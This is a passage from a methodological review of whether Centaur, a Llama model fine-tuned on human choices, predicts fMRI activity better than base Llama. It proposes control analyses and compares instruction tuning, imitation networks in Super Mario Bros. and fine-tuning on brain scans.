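| Llama | 12.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Centaur | 13.0% | 14.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Centaur leads Llama by 1 percentage point when each is used alone, but by only half a point when each is combined with the cognitive model. So half of the gain from fine-tuning was information already in the cognitive model. The other half comes from something else in Centaur's states, which could be a subtle feature of human decision-making or just a clearer record of the text.

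The combined regression again needs a separate ridge penalty for each group of columns. If the language model adds nothing useful, sampling error in its extra weights can push R²(both) below R²(cognitive model alone), making the unique share negative. An analyst should keep these negative values when averaging over players, because setting them to zero would bias the average upwards.

### Results by region

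Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. The players used their right hand in the scanner, so the researchers suggest this result may reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

A simpler explanation is that activity in the left motor cortex mainly reflects whether the player pressed a button, not which option they chose. If the players pressed all the buttons with the right hand, this region was active whichever option they chose. Different fingers activate slightly different spots, but averaging over a whole atlas region removes most of that difference. Suppose a press raises the region's activity by one unit, feedback leaves it unchanged, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Two thirds of the events are choices, so the kind of event alone explains 18% of the variance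 and gives a correlation of 0.43. A model could reach this correlation without predicting which option the player would choose.

Predicting a participant's choice may not even be enough to predict which finger they use. In Daw and colleagues' version of the task, the options at each stage swapped sides at random from round to round, so choosing the same option twice could require different buttons. If the options also swapped sides in the later scans, the choice would predict the finger only when combined with the screen layout.

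The left motor cortex result is also about Centaur's own score, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning helped most there. To compare Centaur with Llama, Binz and colleagues selected regions that earlier work had linked to behaviour. Centaur scored higher than both Llama and the cognitive model in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum where the original study had found a prediction-error effect. The pattern was similar in the medial prefrontal cortex, where that study had also found an effect, and in the sensory and motor cortices.

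These gains don't distinguish between the three explanations. Shared computation could explain the gains in the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex, and better tracking of the choice could explain the gain in motor cortex. The sensory regions could be responding to either the pictures on the screen or the feel of the button. Clearer information about the task could raise the score in all of these regions. This fits a remark in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that brain activity in such tasks often reflects fairly direct demands such as vision and movement.

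The accumbens finding, which looks like the best evidence for shared computation, is weaker than it seems. With a learning rate of 0.4 and treasure appearing at random half the time, the result r alone accounts for 80% of the variance in surprise. A model could therefore predict accumbens activity better just by recording the coins more clearly, without a better estimate of what the player expected.

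Binz and colleagues also averaged each cortical region's score over both hemispheres for this comparison, so the averaged scores can't be used to test the motor explanation by comparing the two sides. If Centaur's advantage comes from the button presses, it should be larger in the left motor cortex than in the right. An equal gain on both sides would suggest a more general cause, such as a better record of when decisions were difficult.

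### Separating the explanations

A better test would add two groups of columns to the encoding models for both language models. The first group describes events and movements: the options on the screen, the transition, the reward, the chosen option, the side of the button and the reaction time. For feedback events, it should also include the next button press, because the blood responses to the feedback and the press can overlap. The second group contains the values and surprises from the hybrid model, with separate columns for habit and planning.

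The analyst would fit and score the events before choices separately from those after feedback. For each kind of event, the gain from fine-tuning is

gain = R²(columns + Centaur) − R²(columns + Llama)

The analyst calculates the difference between the two models' scores with no extra columns, then with the first group, then with both groups. The analyst doesn't need to subtract the score of the extra columns alone, because it is the same for both models and cancels out.

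| Gain after adding events and movements | Gain after also adding values and surprises | Most likely reason for the original gain |
|---|---|---|
| disappears | stays near zero | Centaur represented the events or the coming choice more clearly |
| remains | disappears | Centaur had better estimates of value or surprise |
| remains | remains | Centaur represented something that neither group describes |

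A drop in the gain does not always count against Centaur. A gain that disappears with the first group of controls was probably uninteresting. But if training on choices had taught Centaur to compute values as people do, we would expect the gain to remain with the first group and disappear with the second. The last row is harder to interpret because the hybrid model may be wrong about how people play, and Feher da Silva and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility.

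For brain activity after feedback, the most informative comparison uses only the rounds that ended in treasure, where surprise varies only with the player's expectation. However, one scanning block has only about 50 feedback events, perhaps half of them with treasure, so each player's scores would be very noisy. The analyst would need to hold out each block in turn for testing and average the scores over all 94 players.

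Controlling for the choice can remove some of the signal of interest, because people tend to choose what they value. Suppose V is better than F by 0.2 in half the rounds and worse by 0.2 in the other half, and β is 5. The player picks the better ship 73% of the time, and the choice accounts for 21% of the variance in the value difference, so most of a value signal would remain after this control. Reaction time is more of a problem, because slow responses can be a direct result of a difficult decision, so it makes sense to report the gain with and without the reaction-time column.

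A simpler check is to add one column to Llama's states, containing the log odds that Centaur assigns to the two options before each choice. If Llama then predicts brain activity as well as Centaur does, Centaur's preference between the options accounts for its whole advantage before choices. This wouldn't separate value from movement, but it would rule out more elaborate explanations of what fine-tuning changed.

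The analyst can also check without brain data whether the language models represent the hybrid model's quantities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* does not credit Centaur with human-like planning because it has no explicit representation of the transition odds. That judgement is about the architecture, and the planned values could still be present in the residual stream. A ridge regression from the internal states to Plan(V) − Plan(F), tested on new players, would show whether they are. If Centaur's states predicted this difference no better than Llama's, better planning would be unlikely to explain Centaur's higher brain score.

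Binz and colleagues don't report an analysis with these controls. The video-game study by Botos and colleagues has the closest comparison, between language models and a planning agent, but it was also uneven. For the two-step task, the transcripts already contain the rewards, transitions and choices, and the hybrid model takes seconds to run. The only other data needed are the side and timing of each button press, which have to come from the original behavioural records.

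## Other kinds of fine-tuning compared: instructions, imitation of players and brain data

No one has yet run the controls that would isolate what Centaur gained from training on human choices, but researchers have measured how several other kinds of training affect a model's ability to predict brain activity. They have trained language models to follow instructions, small networks to copy people playing a video game, and models directly on brain scans. The results give a rough idea of how large a gain to expect and how easily it can disappear.

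### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on requests paired with suitable answers, so that it does what the user asks instead of just continuing the text. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also makes a model better at predicting brain activity. They compared 17 instruction-tuned models with the eight base models they were tuned from. The models came from Google's T5 and Meta's original LLaMA families and had between 77 million and 33 billion parameters. The brain data came from three fMRI studies, in which people read short passages, listened to stories, or read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time.

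Instruction tuning raised the prediction score by 6.2% on average, with gains of 6.9% for the passages, 8.0% for the stories and 3.8% for the chapter. These are relative gains on scores that were mostly around 0.2, so the correlation typically rose by about 0.01, close to Centaur's gain of 0.007 for sentence reading.

Aw and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA themselves on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and measured its brain score at regular intervals. The score rose during training. When they repeated the training without the instructions, the score still rose, but less. So the gain came partly from the extra text and partly from learning to connect requests with answers.

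Individual models differed widely from the average. The 800-million-parameter T5 gained 17% from one kind of tuning and 26% from another, while the 11-billion-parameter T5 lost 2 to 3%. The five tuned versions of LLaMA gained only about 2% on average. Aw and colleagues left four GPT-2 models out of the main results because they did little better than chance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All four scored slightly lower after tuning.

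Aw and colleagues suggest that the larger models had little room to improve because they were already close to the noise ceiling. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 0.226 before tuning, slightly above the average ceiling of 0.224, so either the ceiling estimates are too low or the scores are too high. The scores may well be too high, because Hadidi and colleagues later found that shuffled splits inflated scores on the same passages and stories. Aw and colleagues scored these two datasets with software from Schrimpf and colleagues' group, so their scores may be inflated in the same way. They held out whole scanning runs for the *Harry Potter* chapter, where the gain was smallest.

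They also checked whether tuning brought the models closer to human behaviour. People read unexpected words more slowly, so reading times should correlate with how improbable each word is under a model. For half of the models, tuning left this correlation unchanged or lowered it. The brain score can therefore rise without a better match to behaviour, at least for reading. Centaur improved on both, but the reading result makes it harder to assume that one improvement caused the other.

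### Evidence for model size instead

Later work suggests that model size is the more important factor. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, used brain scans of 50 people reading science articles while a camera tracked their eyes. Readers often glance back at an earlier word. A language model's attention is loosely similar because it determines how much each earlier word contributes to the current one. Gao and colleagues took one layer's attention weights for every pair of words in a sentence and used ridge regression to predict the brain signal when the reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one.

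Larger versions of LLaMA, up to 65 billion parameters, predicted brain activity better, although the improvement from 13 to 30 billion was barely detectable (P = 0.051). Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, did no better than LLaMA models of the same size, and no brain area showed a significant difference. Gao and colleagues got the same result with people listening to a Chinese audiobook, using Llama 3 and its tuned version at 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that used eye movements but no brain scans, also found a benefit from size but none from tuning.

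The effect of size may be due to the number of predictors in the regression. Each layer of LLaMA computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, 32 in the smallest model and 64 in the largest, so the largest model gave the regression twice as many predictors. Nastase (2025), in *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, points out that in other studies, larger models kept their advantage after researchers reduced all the models to the same number of dimensions. The number of predictors doesn't affect the comparison of tuned and base models, which have the same number of attention weights.

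But the result for tuning has a different weakness. Attention weights show which words a model draws on, but not what it does with them. In most pairs of models, tuning barely changed these weights, so it could hardly have changed how well they predicted anything. Aw and colleagues instead used the models' internal states, which may have changed more, so both studies could be right.

The reading task may also have been a poor test of instruction tuning. Tuning changed the attention weights much more when Gao and colleagues put an instruction such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before the text, but the people in the scanner had no such instruction. The closest test used scans of people answering questions about the audiobook. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on these scans (0.259 against 0.243), but the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored lower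 (0.211 against 0.219). Nastase leaves open whether instruction tuning helps with particular tasks, and whether other kinds of fine-tuning would do better.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting the words of the articles. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* reports an average loss of 4.88 for the smallest LLaMA and 5.38 for Alpaca, where lower is better. Alpaca's brain score was still about the same as LLaMA's. So fine-tuning can make next-word prediction somewhat worse without lowering the brain score, which is consistent with Centaur's result for sentence reading.

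Instruction tuning only loosely resembles Centaur's training. Alpaca learned from answers that GPT-3 wrote, and Vicuna from conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Another language model wrote much of this fine-tuning data, and none of it recorded how people behave in an experiment.

### Networks that imitate players

A study of *Super Mario Bros.* is a closer parallel, because some of its networks learned to predict what a person did. *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviews, uses brain scans of five people who each played the game for about 15 hours. The researchers trained small networks of the same design on frames from the game and varied only the training goal. One network learned to get through the levels by reinforcement learning. The imitation networks, one for each player, learned to predict which buttons that player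 pressed next. Another network learned to reproduce the features that a large photo-recognition network extracts from each frame. An untrained network served as the control.

The reinforcement-learning network predicted brain activity best and the imitation networks came second, but the differences were small. According to one reviewer's summary, the untrained network explained about 6 or 7% of the variance, and learning to play or imitate added only one or two percentage points.

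During training, the imitation networks' brain scores rose along with their ability to predict button presses, with a correlation above 0.7 for four of the five players. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning to predict a person's actions can improve brain prediction. However, almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with the brain score. After training, how well the networks imitated players on a given level was only weakly related to how well they predicted brain activity on that level. The imitation and reinforcement-learning networks had nearly the same pattern of brain scores across levels (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), although they were good at different levels. The pattern depended more on the levels themselves, or on how people's brains responded to them, than on how well a network had mastered them.

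The reinforcement-learning network was trained without data on human button presses, yet it did slightly better than the networks that imitated people. In this game, human behaviour was not a better training target than the game's own rewards, and the same could be true of Centaur.

All the networks predicted brain activity well in almost the same areas, although the researchers had expected those that learned to act to do especially well in sensorimotor areas. For the same player, the different networks' maps of prediction accuracy had an average correlation of 0.97. A high score in motor cortex is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something about movement.

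### Why the scores fell on new levels

The researchers had kept two of the game's 22 levels out of training. On these levels, every network's brain score dropped sharply. On average, the reinforcement-learning network still did best, but the imitation networks lost their small advantage over the untrained network and scored below it.

Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, found the same problem with an even simpler comparison. They predicted the scans from a trained network, an untrained network and the raw contents of the game console's memory. On familiar levels, all three explained roughly 30% of the variance in the best-predicted areas, though the trained network had a small but significant lead. On new levels all three did much worse, and the drop was generally larger than any difference between them. The console's memory records everything that happens in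 the game but does not resemble a brain, so its high score on familiar levels must come from information about the game.

The eLife reviewers disagreed about the cause of the drop. One pointed out that the untrained network's score fell too, although it had no training that could have made it brittle, and suspected that the ridge regression had overfitted. Another argued that the regression could not have caused the drop, because the researchers had not fitted it to either set of test data, and suggested that the two new levels were unusual or that the analysis contained an error.

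The first explanation seems more convincing. The test data from familiar levels came from new playthroughs of the same 20 levels the researchers had used to fit the regression. A regression that had learned how the brain responds to the scenery and enemies of those levels would do well on another playthrough and badly elsewhere. The new levels may also have been unusual, which is hard to rule out with only two. The researchers acknowledge that the regression generalised poorly. eLife published their preprint unrevised, without a reply to the reviews.

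Binz and colleagues also fitted and tested each regression on the same player and the same game, using different blocks of the session. An analyst could instead fit one regression to the players who got the magic-carpet story and test it on those who got the abstract version. Scores would probably fall for both Llama and Centaur, because the regression could no longer adapt to the individual player. If Centaur still scored higher, its advantage could not depend on the details of one cover story.

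### Training on brain scans

Researchers can also fine-tune a language model directly to predict brain activity, which gives a benchmark for how much fine-tuning can change the prediction score. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google, using fMRI scans of nine people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They added a linear layer that predicted the scans from BERT's output, then trained the layer and BERT's own weights together. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of layer with BERT's weights frozen, which amounts to an ordinary encoding model.

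Each model's score was how often its predictions for 20 scans were closer to the real scans than to 20 others from the same run. Guessing would be right half the time. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the baseline on scanning runs they had not trained on, particularly in brain areas involved in language.

A model could improve by adapting to the quirks of one person's brain. To test this, Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the participant with the most predictable brain activity, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer for each of the other participants. It still predicted their brain activity better than the baseline did, so some of what it had learned applied to other people. But everyone had read the same chapter, so this test couldn't show whether the benefit would extend to other texts.

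Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tested this with more data. They trained two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, on scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The models learned to predict all three people's scans from the preceding ten seconds of audio. Moussa and Toneva used low-rank adapters of rank 8, the same rank as Centaur's, and found that neither higher ranks nor retraining the whole model worked better.

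Tuning raised the prediction score in language areas by up to 50%. For people whose scans Moussa and Toneva had not used in training, the tuned models needed about a fifth of the usual data to match the original model's best score. A model tuned on one person's scans needed about twice as much data as the model tuned on three people's. Scores also improved on a separate dataset, in which 16 other people listened to a different story. That improvement was almost as large as the one from tuning on those 16 people's scans directly.

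Their controls make the result more convincing. In one, they trained the speech models further on the same stories with the original objective and no brain scans. This didn't improve the score, so exposure to the stories could not explain the gain. In another, they trained the models to predict the internal states of Llama 2, a text model that represents meaning better than speech models do. This raised the score, but by less than training on scans did, and the gain levelled off as they added data.

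The control with the same audio is equivalent to training Llama on Psych-101 without directing it at the human choices. The Llama 2 control is a reason to be cautious about large percentage improvements. Speech models lack much of the information about meaning that language areas respond to, so they have more to gain than a large text model, and there is little reason to expect a 50% improvement from Llama 3.1 70B. Scores in the auditory cortex fell slightly, possibly because Moussa and Toneva used the later layers, which represent meaning more than sound.

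### Making a model worse at predicting the brain

If a model's ability to predict brain activity reflects something useful, removing that ability should harm the model. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained a linear layer to predict fMRI scans from each model's internal states, but reversed the sign of the gradient before passing it back to the model. The model therefore learned to produce states from which the layer could not predict the scans. Merlin and Toneva also kept training the model to predict words, so that it would not lose its general ability with language.

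For the control, they repeated the procedure with the scans in shuffled order, which keeps the unusual training method but breaks the link between the text and the brain activity. They used only participants for whom the procedure had worked as intended, meaning that the brain score was significantly lower than the control's and word prediction was not significantly different. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, six of the eight participants met both criteria.

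They then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets, using a simple classifier to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation, from the model's internal states. Overall, the controls scored higher significantly more often than the models that predicted brain activity badly. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the procedure had removed less of the brain-related information.

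Activity in language areas varies with the meanings of words and their roles in a sentence. To make this activity unpredictable, a model has to discard or obscure information about meaning and grammar, and classifiers that need the same information then fail. These failures are good evidence that brain scores depend partly on linguistically useful information and not just on signals like position in the text. Merlin and Toneva go further and conclude that a model needs alignment with the brain to keep its linguistic competence. The narrower conclusion seems safer, because the evidence doesn't show that a model has to process language as the brain does.

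The control may also have changed the model's internal states less than the real scans did, because shuffled scans contain nothing predictable for the model to remove. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans well, and these beat the controls in every setting. But their training differed from that of the controls in two ways, since it used the correct scans and left out the sign reversal. The results were mixed when these models were compared with the original models.

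The same method could test whether Centaur's brain score is related to its ability to predict choices. A researcher could train Centaur to predict the two-step scans badly while continuing to train it on human choices, then test it on new players. If its brain score fell to Llama's level and it still predicted choices just as well, whatever improved the brain score was not needed for predicting choices. If its choice predictions also got worse, the brain score and the choice predictions would depend on at least some of the same information.

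### Comparing the gains

The table leaves out Merlin and Toneva's study, because its main aim was to lower the score.

| Study | Training target | Comparison | Gain in brain prediction | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aw and colleagues | answers to instructions | base model; same training without instructions | 6.2% on average, about 2% for LLaMA | average gains on all three datasets |
| Gao and colleagues | answers to instructions, conversations | base model of the same size | none | none for a Chinese audiobook either |
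| *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* | a player's button presses | untrained network; networks with other goals | one or two percentage points of variance | behind the untrained network on two new levels |
| Schwartz and colleagues | fMRI scans of readers | frozen BERT with a trained linear layer | higher accuracy, mainly in language areas | held for other readers of the same chapter |
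| Moussa and Toneva | fMRI scans of listeners | original model; same audio without scans | up to 50% | held for new people and a new story |

The gains are in different units, and comparing them also depends on their baselines. A 50% increase in a correlation more than doubles the variance explained (1.5² = 2.25), but it is easier to achieve when the correlation starts low. The gain of one or two percentage points in the video game is small in absolute terms but sizeable relative to the 6 or 7% that the untrained network explained.

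Even so, only the models trained on brain scans showed a gain that clearly carried over to new people. Training on text or behaviour produced small or inconsistent gains, or none at all, so a small gain for Centaur would not be surprising.

The best benchmark for Centaur would be a version of Llama fine-tuned to predict the two-step scans. A researcher could train it on 60 of the 94 players, then compare it with Centaur and the original Llama on the other 34. If training on scans raised the score by 0.05 and training on choices raised it by 0.01, behavioural fine-tuning would have achieved a fifth of the improvement without brain data. If training on scans didn't help either, the result would be harder to interpret, because 60 players might not provide enough data for Llama to learn from. They provide only about 27,000 noisy events, compared with roughly 87,000 scans from the three listeners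 in the speech study.
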